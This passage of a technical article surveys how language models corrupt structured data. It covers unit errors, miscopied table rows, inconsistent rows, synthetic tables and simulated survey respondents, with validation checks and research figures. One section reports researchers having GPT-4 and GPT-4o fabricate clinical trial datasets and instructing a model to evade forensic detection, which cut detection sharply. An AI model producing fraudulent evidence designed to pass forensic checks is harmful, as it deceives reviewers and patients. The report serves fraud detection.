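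A pipeline can record the wrong unit even when the correct one is next to the number. The pipeline used by Manoj and colleagues recorded "5 kV/cm", an electric field strength, as a temperature of 5 K (kelvin).

Arithmetic is another source of error. In *FAITH*, GPT-4.1 restored 91.1% of the numbers it could look up directly and 77.8% of those that required calculating with two quantities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did better on these calculations (96.3%) than on direct lookups (91.8%). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the results do not show how well they would calculate when filling in a schema with no space for working.

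Running the calculation in code does not help if the model chooses the wrong formula. In one test sentence, a fund buys 90% of a venture that has bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million, and the model has to work out what the fund paid. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied 62.1 by 0.9 and answered $55.9 million. The multiplication is right, but the answer should be $20.2 million because a mortgage of about $39.7 million covered most of the purchase.

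### Damage when other software loads the data

Strict validation usually catches wrong data types. Singh and colleagues report a separate score for correct types, but on Wikipedia passages it equals the share of valid outputs for all 21 models. Type errors can still arise later if a spreadsheet or database converts values without warning when it loads the record.

A supplier code such as 00420 can lose its leading zeros at two points. JSON does not allow leading zeros in numbers, so if the schema declares the code as a number, the model has to write 420. If the schema declares it as text, the zeros survive in the JSON, but Excel will normally drop them when it opens a CSV copy. Converting text to a number is harmless for a quantity such as "120" but harmful for an identifier. Excel also keeps only 15 significant digits, so the last digit of a 16-digit card number becomes zero.

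A spreadsheet program may convert only some of the dates in a column. With US settings, Excel reads 03/04/2026 as March 4 but leaves 13/04/2026 as text, because there is no thirteenth month. If the dates came from a British document, the first should be 3 April, and the second is missing from date calculations.

Several common tools convert null to zero. JavaScript's Number function converts null to 0, and an Excel formula that multiplies a blank cell by 2 returns 0. The record for Farrow Mills would then show zero employees when the number is unknown. Real values can also become null. By default, the Python library pandas treats the text "NA" as a missing value, which deletes Namibia's country code.

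Comparing the loaded table cell by cell with the original JSON will catch all these changes. Counting nulls before and after loading is a quicker test for missing values, but it will not detect a lost zero in a supplier code.

### Type and range rules

A type rule should reflect how people use a field. Nobody adds up supplier codes or phone numbers, so those fields should be text even if they contain only digits. A date pattern of four, two and two digits accepts 2024-02-31, so the software also needs to check that the date exists.

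A range rule works best for quantities that vary little. Lattice constants vary so little that a value below 1 Å is suspicious. Company revenues vary far more. A limit high enough for the world's largest companies, some of which have revenues above $600 billion, would accept Corvane's 310,000 million dollars. If the companies are all small or medium-sized, a range of 1 to 10,000 million dollars would reject it. But if revenues are spread evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, the rule would reject three quarters of values wrongly multiplied by 1,000 and only a quarter of those multiplied by 10.

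Manoj and colleagues tested range limits on artificial data with known errors. The limits caught 38% of unit errors and raised no false alarms. The percentage depends on how they generated the data, but the result shows that most unit errors can stay within a plausible range.

### Keeping the unit beside the value

The schema can ask the model to copy the number and its unit separately, leaving the conversion to code:

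```
"revenue": {"as_printed": "310,000", "value": 310000,
            "currency": "USD", "scale": "thousand"}
```

Code then multiplies 310,000 by 1,000 and stores 310 million dollars. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) supports this design. Its pipeline uses Claude Fable 5 to read data from physics papers. Asking the model to convert units caused ambiguity, which the researchers resolved by having it keep the plotted values and doing every conversion in code.

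Keeping the printed text also lets software compare it with the stored number. Manoj and colleagues found one constant that was 783 in the text field and 7.83 in the number field. The number was right and the text was wrong, so software should not automatically treat either as correct. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) also recommends storing the conditions and source of each value, and flagging implausible values instead of discarding them. None of this helps if the model misreads the heading and records "million" for "thousand", because the code will then convert the number incorrectly.

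A dimensional check tests whether a unit measures the right kind of quantity. It would reject a revenue in kilograms but accept grams per litre in place of milligrams per litre, because both measure mass per volume. It would also accept the temperature extracted from "5 kV/cm", because the pipeline had already changed the unit to kelvin.

### Recomputing values that depend on each other

Equations can catch errors of scale that a dimensional check misses. Manoj and colleagues used a physical law that links three constants of a crystal, *e* = 2*dc*. The pipeline had extracted 5.16 coulombs per square metre for *e* and 25 gigapascals for *c*, which imply:

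*d* = 5.16 ÷ (2 × 25 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.03 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per volt

The extracted value was 10.73 rather than 103 picometres per volt. The ratio of 9.6 is close to ten, which suggests a unit error. In a separate test with similar equations, the researchers planted ten errors and caught eight. One of the two they missed was a change of 10%, which was smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

In the running example, the last column should equal revenue divided by employees. For Corvane, the division gives $500 million, but the table has $500,000. The factor of exactly 1,000 suggests a scale error. For Dunmore Paper, the division gives $114,000, but the table has $150,000. Multiplying $150,000 by 500 employees gives revenue of $75 million, which is $18 million more than the $57 million in the table. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so the difference of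 18 suggests that the model wrote 57 for 75.

This check works only if the model copies the last column from the document. If it calculates the column from its own wrong revenue, it will write $114,000 and the row will be consistent.

Recomputing can show that a set of figures is inconsistent without showing which one is wrong. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also report accuracy by question type. Weighting these scores by the number of questions of each type reproduces the overall scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. For Claude Sonnet 4 it gives at most 93.0%, but the published overall score is 95.6%, so at least one of the figures reported for that model must be wrong.

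The error may also be in the source. *FinAuditing* (2025) gives the example of a company filing that reports 255,500,000 for an item whose breakdown implies 142,400,000. A model that extracted the reported figure correctly would still fail a check against the breakdown.

### Comparing with the previous year

Scale errors usually multiply a number by a power of ten, so they are easy to see when the number is compared with an earlier figure. Manoj and colleagues divide each value by the median of other reports of the same quantity. They treat a discrepancy as a probable unit or decimal error if the base-10 logarithm of this ratio is within 0.12 of a whole number other than zero. The same rule can be used to check a company's revenue against last year's.

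Suppose the database has revenues of 295 million dollars for Corvane and 71 million for Dunmore from the year before:

- Corvane: log₁₀(310000 ÷ 295) ≈ 3.02, which is close to 3
- Dunmore: log₁₀(57 ÷ 71) ≈ −0.10, which is close to 0

The rule flags Corvane and suggests dividing by 1,000. Dunmore's revenue appears to have fallen by 20%, which is plausible for a paper company, but it actually rose by 6%. In the artificial data, this kind of repair brought 92% of the repaired values within a factor of 1.26 of the true figure. Some of the rest had other errors that happened to be close to a power of ten, so the database should keep the original number alongside the repaired one.

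A check that compares a figure with the previous year's should take the earlier figure from last year's stored record. Annual reports often print both years in the same table, and a model that misreads the heading will give both figures the same wrong scale, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

Applied to four of the wrong cells in the running example, the checks give these results:

| Check | 310000 for 310 | 57 for 75 | "120" for 120 | 450 for null |
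|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict type rule | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Revenue between 1 and 10,000 | Catches | Misses | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Dimensional check | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Revenue ÷ employees | Catches | Catches | Misses if software converts the text | Cannot run without revenue |
| Last year's revenue | Catches | Misses | Does not apply | Does not apply |

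Dunmore's 57 would pass every check if the document did not give revenue per employee. Wrong digits also went undetected in the artificial data. Manoj and colleagues combined their checks with predictions from similar materials and comparisons between papers, and caught every unit or scale error but only 57% of the corrupted digits.

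## Values changed and rows lost in copying

A model copies data by generating every value again as new tokens, so the copy can contain errors even when the original is correct. The model can shorten a name, take a value from the next row, merge two rows or stop before the end.

A model copying a table also has to keep its place without a counter, which is hard when neighbouring rows look alike. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* gives an example in which the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was asked to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. The model went through the table row by row but listed only 19 rows, leaving out one of seven consecutive first places. It checked its count several times, including by renumbering the rows from zero, but made the same omission each time and answered 16 instead of 17.

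### Misquoted and omitted table values

The paper, which appeared in June 2026, calls such mistakes data referencing errors. There are two types. In an incorrect citation, the response gives a value or heading that does not match the table, for instance because the model read the wrong column. In omitted information, the response leaves out part of a set it should cover completely, such as all teams with more than five wins. Arithmetic mistakes and misunderstood questions don't count.

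The researchers asked models questions about Wikipedia tables, then gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 the responses and the correct answers and used it to look for these errors.

| Model | Responses with at least one error | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% | 77.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.5% | 55.7% |

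Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, but Llama 4 Scout, which is larger than any of them, made the most. The rates are per response, so a model that quotes many cells while reasoning has more chances to make an error. The lowest rate is uncertain because human annotators agreed with only 92.7% of a sample of Claude's judgements. Telling Qwen3 8B not to omit or misquote anything reduced its rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%.

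Nearly half of Qwen3 8B's flawed responses (47%) still reached the right answer. In one, the model compared scores for translation from Turkish and quoted 0.704 where the table has 0.714, which the paper presents as a misquoted number. The response also gives 0.744 for another method that scored 0.762. Both wrong figures are the same methods' scores for Chinese, one column to the right, so the model probably read the wrong column rather than mistyping a digit.

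The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic, a model that reads the table and part of a response and flags referencing errors. Training raised its F1 from 69.5% to 78.2%. Half of the test cases contained an error, so flagging every case would have scored 66.7%, only slightly below the untrained model.

When the critic rejected part of a response, the original model rewrote it, up to eight times. This reduced the error rate from 14.0% to 10.1% for Qwen3 8B and from 46.5% to 36.9% for Llama 4 Scout. On questions about company finances, Qwen3 8B's error rate fell only from 33.6% to 31.2%. Rewriting helps because the model can often read the value correctly on another attempt, but most errors remained. The study tested only open-weight models, so it gives no rates for the strongest commercial ones.

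### Copying long lists

A model copying a list must reproduce every value, not just the few cells that answering a question may require. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open-weight models to copy lists of 100, 300 or 500 long decimal numbers into Python code. The models copied the list perfectly in 41% of the 2,200 attempts with 100 numbers and in none of the 4,400 attempts with 300 or 500.

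Random slips cannot explain this drop. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied 100 numbers perfectly in all of its roughly 200 attempts, which makes about 20,000 numbers without an error. If each number had the same chance *q* of being right, a record like that would imply that *q* is at least about 0.99985. The chance of copying 300 numbers perfectly would then be at least

0.99985³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The model never managed it, and its attempts contained 74% of the numbers on average. It must have lost its place, stopped early or reached a length limit. Haque and colleagues suspect that a limit was partly responsible but did not have the output lengths to confirm it.

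### A travel agent that retypes flights

In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hoang measured copying errors in the commercial travel assistant mentioned earlier. Hoang tested 50 queries with each of four ways of delivering the flights, for 200 trials. The trials used real search results saved in advance, so each had a known correct answer. The model received the list of flights with a fixed instruction to present it, so it did not have to interpret a customer's request.

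In three of the four conditions, the model wrote out the flights as a Markdown table (the plain-text format that chatbots use), as a block of JSON, or as JSON through the provider's structured-output mode. It corrupted 11% to 13% of the cells in each format, with errors such as wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows.

This loss could come from truncated answers rather than from one displayed value in eight being wrong, because Hoang's rule of giving no credit for a wrong number of rows applied here too. Six truncated answers out of 50 would produce a loss of 12%.

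Despite their similar averages, the formats also performed differently on the largest results. One lost rows without warning, and another exceeded a streaming limit, which broke the connection. Only the structured-output mode delivered the whole table, and it took 1.5 times as long. The broken connection is less harmful than the lost rows because the customer can see that something went wrong.

In the fourth condition, the server sent the search tool's records directly to the customer's screen, alongside the model's text. This was 3.8 times faster than Markdown, and the displayed records were 100% accurate because the model never wrote the values. The model could still make errors in the accompanying text, such as naming the wrong flight as the cheapest.

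The evidence comes from one deployment, and the paper's only author works for the company that runs it. The test used 50 queries per format, so few trials can have involved very large tables.

### Larger tables and repeated copying

Hoang's November 2026 follow-up gives better evidence on table size. In full conversations, where customers narrowed down their results step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 92.3% of answers entirely right with direct delivery, about twice its share when it retyped the flights. In a separate test, Hoang gave the model the first 5 to 100 rows of the same search results and always asked for the afternoon departures:

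| Rows supplied | Retyped answers fully right | Direct delivery fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 18 answers. Stronger models could handle larger tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors on tables of up to 25 rows and got half of its answers right at 198 rows, while GPT-4o-mini was failing on tables with fewer than ten rows. Developers have since released much better models, which probably start to fail at larger table sizes.

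The model had to select the afternoon flights as well as copy them, so copying alone did not cause the whole drop. In nearly all the failures in the size tests, the rows were genuine but the model returned the wrong set of them. In 96 of the 99 failed answers Hoang examined, essentially every value in the rows was right. In one conversation, the model returned 55 of the 74 flights that matched a request. When the customer then asked for afternoon departures, it worked from its own shortened table and listed 45 flights instead of 11. Altered flight numbers were less common, occurring in 25 of 943 answers.

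Errors also accumulate when a model rewrites the same file repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content. These edits required more judgement than plain copying.

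Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best ones mainly altered it. Counting rows is therefore likely to catch fewer errors as models improve. If the original table is available, software can match the rows by key and compare every cell, which catches both deletions and alterations.

GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3% when Laban and colleagues gave it tools to read and write files and run code, although their setup was basic. The model used code alone for only 45% of the edits and often wrote out the files itself, which exposed the data to the same copying errors.

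### Passing data by reference

The alternative is for the model to specify which data it wants and for ordinary code to fetch the values. Suppose a database holds the correct version of the table of six companies, and a user asks for those with revenue above $100 million. Instead of retyping rows, the model can write a query:

```
SELECT * FROM companies WHERE revenue_usd_m > 100
```

The database returns Arden Tools and Corvane Shipping, with all 14 cells exactly as stored. The query would be the same length if 10,000 companies matched.

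The same idea works between tools. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the model can write a reference such as `$1.events[0].id`, and the software replaces it with the identifier from the first tool's result. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) stores large results outside the model's input and gives the model a short pointer that other tools can use. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, the model writes a program to move customer contacts from a spreadsheet into the sales database Salesforce, so the contacts don't have to pass through the model.

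If the model has to read some of the data, the software should clearly mark any truncation. The system in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) shows the beginning and end of a long result, with a notice giving the result's full size and the location of the complete file. The model can then search that file for the missing part.

### Wrong rows and wrong queries

Passing data by reference prevents changes to the values, but the model can still request the wrong ones. These mistakes are possible with the six companies:

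| Request | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $100 million | `revenue_usd_m > 100000000` | No rows, because the column is in millions |
| At least 500 employees | `employees > 500` | Dunmore Paper, with exactly 500, is missing |
| Fewer than 1,000 employees | `employees < 1000` | Farrow Mills is missing without warning, because its headcount is null |
| Eskel Software's revenue | `id = 'C4'` | 75, which is Dunmore Paper's revenue |

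Every value returned is genuine, so comparing the cells with the database would not reveal any of these errors.

Wrong filter settings caused 22 of the 26 failures with direct delivery in Hoang's main test. The settings differed from the intended ones in 92 answers, but still selected exactly the right rows in 70 of them. Results depended on the model, and GPT-4o-mini got only 67.0% of answers right with direct delivery. The comparison may slightly favour direct delivery, because the same filtering program produced both its results and the answer key.

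Software can also introduce errors. At one point, the travel assistant's framework silently discarded a date range that the filter did not support, so a customer who asked for a week of flights received only one day's, two flights instead of six. A tool that rejects unknown settings would show an error instead of silently omitting flights.

Writing code is not always more accurate than reading the data directly. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, compared the two methods on 1,298 questions about JSON data from services such as hotel booking and product search. Code gave better overall results for 13 of 15 models, but ten models did better without it when they only had to look up a value. These were the changes when GPT-4o switched from answering directly to writing code:

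| Type of question | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 1% | 14% |
| Select matching entries | 26% | 8% |
| Combine entries, as in a total | 40% | 2% |

The percentages are shares of all questions of each type. GPT-4o's code almost always ran, so its remaining errors came mainly from misunderstanding the question or the data. In one dataset, the schema did not show that the prices were text beginning with "USD", so code that expected numbers would fail or give a wrong result. Kate and colleagues got the best results from code when the model saw the full data before writing the code, and a shortened sample was better than no data.

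A query is also much easier to check than a retyped table. The travel assistant could display "afternoon departures, at least two seats" above the results, so a customer would notice a wrong filter. When the model picks a single row, the software can require both the identifier and the name. It would then reject a request for C4 under the name Eskel Software, because C4 is Dunmore Paper.

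## Rows that contradict one another

A row can look right on its own and still conflict with another row. In the running example, Arden Tools and Eskel Software are both in Germany, but Arden uses the euro and Eskel uses the Swiss franc. A model generates each row based on the text before it, so the euro in the first row makes the euro more likely in the fifth but does not guarantee it. Schemas mostly describe one record at a time, so they don't prevent this kind of conflict. JSON Schema can forbid two identical entries in a list, but not two different entries with the same id.

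Rows that are plausible individually can be impossible in combination. *Synthetic Data Generation for Screen Time and App Usage* (2025) used language models to generate logs of smartphone use. One prompt produced sessions of realistic length but no breaks between them long enough for the simulated users to sleep.

### Rules for a whole table

Database designers use several kinds of rules to prevent such conflicts. In the formulas below, t and u are any two different rows, X is one or more columns, and t[X] is the value or values of row t in X.

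| Rule | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Key uniqueness | t[K] ≠ u[K] | No two companies share an id |
| Functional dependency, X → Y | If t[X] = u[X], then t[Y] = u[Y] | Companies in the same country have the same currency |
| Foreign key | Every t has a row r in another table with t[F] = r[K] | Every pair of country and currency appears in a reference list |
| Denial constraint | Conditions p₁, p₂, … pₖ never all hold for t and u | No company has more employees than another, at least as much revenue per employee and yet less revenue |
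| Total | The sum of t[A] over all rows equals S | Revenues add up to the total in the document |

Denial constraints are the most flexible of these. A functional dependency is a denial constraint with two conditions, "same country" and "different currency". Most of these rules are easy to check in a database. This query lists every country that has more than one currency:

```
SELECT country FROM companies
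GROUP BY country HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT currency) > 1
```

For the generated table it returns Germany.

### The six companies under these rules

Suppose the user has a reference list of countries and their currency codes. Suppose also that the document gives a total revenue of $973 million and a total of 4,940 employees for the five companies that report a headcount. If software has already converted the text "120" to a number, the rules expose these wrong cells:

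| Rule | Wrong cells exposed |
|---|---|
| Unique id | None |
| Country determines currency | CHF |
| Revenue consistent with size | None |
| Country and currency in reference list | Canada, Brazil, kroner, CHF |
| Total revenue | 310000, 57 and the null, as a single discrepancy |
| Total employees | 450 |

The functional dependency misses the swap of Canada and Brazil because each country appears only once. The table pairs Canada with the Brazilian real, which is false, but no other row contradicts it. Even for Germany, the rule cannot show whether the euro or the franc is wrong, because the table has only two German companies. A dozen more would probably show which is wrong, unless the model had made the same mistake in all of them.

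The reference list flags Belmar Foods because its country is Canada and its currency is BRL, but does not show which cell is wrong. If the country is wrong, a program that changed the currency to match it would enter CAD, and the row would then pass every rule with two wrong cells instead of one. A model can also produce a consistent but wrong row by moving both values together. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that nearly all the misplaced values they could trace had moved with the rest of their record, so this kind of error may be common.

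Totals can mislead in a similar way. If a scale check has already corrected Corvane's revenue to 310, the column adds up to 901, which is 72 short. The empty cell for Farrow Mills should contain 54, and Dunmore Paper's revenue is 18 too low. Putting 72 in the empty cell would make the total match but leave both rows wrong.

Rules that compare rows catch errors only where the table repeats information. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* reports results for two rule-based error detectors, Holistic and Horizon, on naturally occurring errors in real datasets. The detectors found 83% and 80% of the errors in a table of flights, but only 11% and 3% in a table of films. They probably did better on the flight data because it has several rows about the same flight. Even there, most of the cells they flagged were correct, because when a rule is broken, every cell it compares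 becomes suspect.

### Names and definitions that vary between calls

Inconsistent names can hide a contradiction. If the model had written "Deutschland" as Eskel Software's country, a check of the functional dependency would have found no conflict with Arden Tools in "Germany". Software therefore needs to standardize names before it checks the rules.

Rows are more likely to use different labels for the same category when each row comes from a separate call, for example when a program sends the model one annual report at a time. The model's input doesn't include the earlier rows, so it may classify one toolmaker as "Manufacturing" and the next as "Industrial goods". A closed list of categories in the schema prevents this. For names that can't be listed in advance, the program can include the names used so far in each new prompt.

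Differences in definition are harder to find. One report may give the number of employees at the end of the year, another the average over the year, and a third may count two half-time workers as one. Each cell matches its document and breaks no rule, but the column mixes three quantities. The prompt should state which definition to use, and an extra field can record which one the document used.

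Separate calls are also a poor way to create keys, so ordinary code should assign them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of calls. Two such calls would give the same number at least 61% of the time (0.78²), compared with 1% for a uniform random draw. When the prompt ruled out 42, the most common result was 37.

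### How well models keep dependencies

*Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* reports the difficulty with rows and columns from July 2025 experiments in which models introduced errors on purpose. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, called TableEG, for this task. TableEG averaged 77.8% on a score for similarity to real errors, compared with 50.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo without such training and 49.4% for a rule-based program.

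This is weak evidence about models that are asked to write a correct table. A model could identify every dependency and still score badly because it couldn't predict which mistakes people usually make. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old, and two of the four test datasets had also supplied training data for TableEG.

In preliminary experiments for *LAKEGEN* (2025), a system that generates collections of tables, the even older model text-davinci-003 matched cities and postcodes almost perfectly. These pairs are public facts that appear in many documents. A company's private rule, such as which supplier serves which warehouse, is not in the training data, so the model would have to get it from the prompt.

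### Synthetic tables made on request

Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o to invent records of 6,166 surgical patients and compared them with real patients at a hospital in Seoul. The first prompt described 13 columns without giving any statistics. GPT-4o filled every field and calculated every body mass index (BMI) correctly from height and weight. The patients as a group were very unusual:

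| | Real patients | Generated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Received a transfusion during surgery | 5.3% | 50.2% |
| Had diabetes | 10.4% | 49.9% |
| Not expected to survive without the operation | 0% | 19.0% |
| Average weight | 61.8 kg | 97.4 kg |
| Average length of operation | 2.3 hours | 6.5 hours |

GPT-4o probably wrote a program that drew each number at random from a range, with every value equally likely. The operations lasted from 1 to 12 hours and averaged 6.46, close to the midpoint, and the other numerical columns show the same pattern. The highest BMI, 66.2, belongs to someone with the smallest height in the data (150 cm) and the largest weight (149 kg), so the program apparently chose height and weight independently.

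Barr and colleagues then supplied averages, ranges and percentages from the real data. Twelve of the 13 columns no longer differed significantly from the real ones. The exception was BMI, which GPT-4o had to calculate. They did not test correlations, but the BMI column suggests that height and weight were still unrelated. In that case, the average BMI should be about

61.70 ÷ 1.624² × (1 + 3 × 0.052²) ≈ 23.6

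Here 61.70 is the average weight in kilograms, 1.624 is the average height in metres, and 0.052 is the standard deviation of height divided by its average. The average BMI was 23.60 in the generated data and 23.32 among the real patients, whose weight presumably tended to increase with height. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the generated BMI values also varied too much, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 instead of 3.6. Matching height and weight separately had therefore not reproduced the relationship between them.

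Comparing columns can also miss broken rules. *Synthesis Without Training* (Zhao, Raheem and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on census data in which one column gives a person's education level and another gives the matching number. Only 16 pairs of level and number are valid. Each generator produced 32,561 rows.

| Generator | Rows with an invalid pair | Different pairs in the table |
|---|---|---|
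| TabTreeFormer, a tree-based model | 61.1% | 16 |
| TabDiff, a diffusion model | 0.19% | 30 |
| REaLTabFormer, a language model trained on the table | 0.009% | 19 |
| GenScript, a program written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 16 |

The language model broke the rule in only about three rows, so a spot check could miss them. TabTreeFormer produced 16 different pairs. If all 16 education levels appear in its table, each level is paired with only one number, and the table would satisfy the functional dependency even though most of its rows are wrong. As with Canada and the Brazilian real, only a comparison with the valid pairs would reveal the errors.

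### Building the rules in

GenScript, which Zhao, Raheem and colleagues developed, avoids such errors by having the language model write a program that generates the rows, instead of writing them itself. Code first summarizes the real table. The model proposes rules from this summary, and code tests them against the real rows. The model then writes the program, which calculates dependent values directly and discards any row that breaks another rule. For linked tables, the program creates the rows that others refer to first, so every foreign key has a match. *LAKEGEN* orders its tables in the same way.

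Some of the researchers work for Betterdata AI, a synthetic-data company, but they report the method's weaknesses clearly. GenScript ranked last of the four methods on correlations between columns in all four datasets, because its program reproduces only the relationships it has been given. A classifier trained on GenScript's forest data scored 0.467 on real data, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

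Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, repair tables after another program has generated them. They used four generators, none of them a language model, on seven datasets. Five of the datasets contain equations, such as a subtotal that must equal price times quantity. In three of those five, every generated row broke at least one equation. A language model proposes the rules, and code tests each one on the full real table and returns counterexamples so that the model can revise it. The system keeps a rule if it fails in at most 0.5% of the real rows it applies to.

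After repair, no row broke any of the rules that the system had found and could apply. In one dataset, fixing inequalities before equations left broken inequalities in 24 of 36 runs, while fixing equations first left none. The method checks each row separately, so it does not enforce unique ids.

Automatic repair suits synthetic data because a repaired cell only has to be plausible. In extracted data, the same repair could wrongly set Belmar Foods' currency to the Canadian dollar. When an extracted row breaks a rule, someone should check it against the source document.

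### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. In each call, they describe an imaginary person and ask a question, then collect the answers in a table with one row per person. Any single answer may be believable, so the errors appear only when researchers compare the rows.

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a description and a question, repeating each 50 times. For 57 of them, the answer never changed. The descriptions covered race, sex, age, education, income and political party, but real people who share all six still disagree. The model also didn't vary its answer when it was told to choose one option 70% of the time and another 30%. It chose the first in all 200 calls.

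They measured such errors by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. This distance is 0.30 in the 70/30 example. For 100 questions from real US surveys, simulated respondents had an average distance of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model instead estimated the percentages for the whole population in one call.

Asking for many answers at once also helped. On five artificial tasks, answers listed in a single call had an average distance of 0.03, compared with at least 0.43 for each of eight methods that asked for one answer per call. A model writing a list can take its earlier answers into account. These results come from GPT-4o, which was no longer a leading model in July 2026.

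*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (November 2026) tested predictions registered before the human survey. When 22 questions were ranked by average answer, the simulated and human rankings were fairly similar (rank correlation 0.71), but simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did. They also missed some differences between groups. For example, the model predicted that city and county residents would keep their windows open for almost the same length of time, but city residents kept them open longer. After training on an earlier survey, the model was better at predicting which questions would divide people most, but it still underestimated how much they would disagree.

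Too little variation can also make the relationships between answers too strong. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in each of two answers comes from people's demographic group and the rest from unrelated personal differences. If the group averages for the two answers are perfectly correlated, the correlation among real people is 0.2. A model that always gives the typical answer for a group removes the personal differences and raises the correlation to 1.

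This may partly explain several findings summarized in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). Shi and Haupt found that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated, and Chidichimo and colleagues found models' answers too consistent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method for generating correlated columns, did as well as the best simulated respondents without using a language model. In the surgical patients GPT-4o generated, by contrast, height and weight seem to have been uncorrelated. Checks therefore need to look for correlations that are too weak as well as too strong.

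### The fake clinical trial

In November 2023 Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare used GPT-4 and a code-running tool to fabricate a clinical trial. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), they wanted to show how quickly a model could produce convincing false evidence. The data covered 300 imaginary patients and two kinds of corneal transplant, and showed better results for one operation, although a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both.

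At the request of the journal *Nature*, the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined the data. Some patients' names did not match their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye tests before and after surgery were uncorrelated. No single age is suspicious, but about 60 of 300 would normally end in one of those two digits, with a standard deviation of

√(300 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 7

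A count of 90, for example, would be more than four standard deviations too high.

Wjst's blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* lists further signs in the data: duplicate ids, no missing values, many patients aged exactly 17, and some operations at weekends, when hospitals rarely schedule non-urgent surgery. However, Wjst did not expect a strong correlation between the eye tests, so experts can disagree about which relationships a real dataset should have.

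Datasets made with a later model, GPT-4o, showed many of the same signs. In November 2024, Taloni, Coco and colleagues used it to make 12 datasets for three fictional eye trials (*Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, 2025). Of 304 forensic tests, 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication, including mismatched names, weekend visits, wrongly calculated ages, repeated final digits and correlations close to zero.

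The researchers then gave a custom version of GPT-4o detailed instructions for avoiding detection. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication in its 12 datasets, and four datasets passed as authentic. The signs therefore came largely from how the researchers had asked for the data, and a fabricator who knows the tests can remove most of them. Current models write better code than GPT-4o, so they can probably remove them more easily. Passing these tests is weak evidence that a trial took place, and an investigator would also need records from outside the table. Wjst notes that the fake trial would have had no entry in a trial registry and no backup copy of its data.

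## Finding wrong values without an answer key

Rules and recomputation catch a wrong value only when it conflicts with something else in the data. Comparing every field with the document could find the rest, but would remove much of the benefit of using a model. Several methods instead estimate how doubtful each field is, so people can check the most doubtful ones first.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it misses |
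|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the value | A score for the field | Misreadings that look certain to the model |
| Repeated runs | Several outputs from one model | The share of runs that agree | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Different models | Outputs from two or more models | Agreement or disagreement | Mistakes the models share |
| Verifier model | The document, the schema and the finished record | A score, often with a reason | Mistakes the verifier would also make |
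| Grounding | The value and the document | A location, or none | Genuine values taken from the wrong place |

Researchers usually compare such methods by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct field gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, measured it on 267 fields that GPT-4o had extracted from real invoices, 26.6% of them wrongly:

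| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier using only OCR signals | 0.896 |
| Classifier combining 40 signals | 0.928 |

Kumar, of the software company Perfios, trained the two classifiers on 1,072 labelled fields from the same kind of invoice. The other three signals used no training data, so the comparison favours the classifiers.

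### Token probabilities

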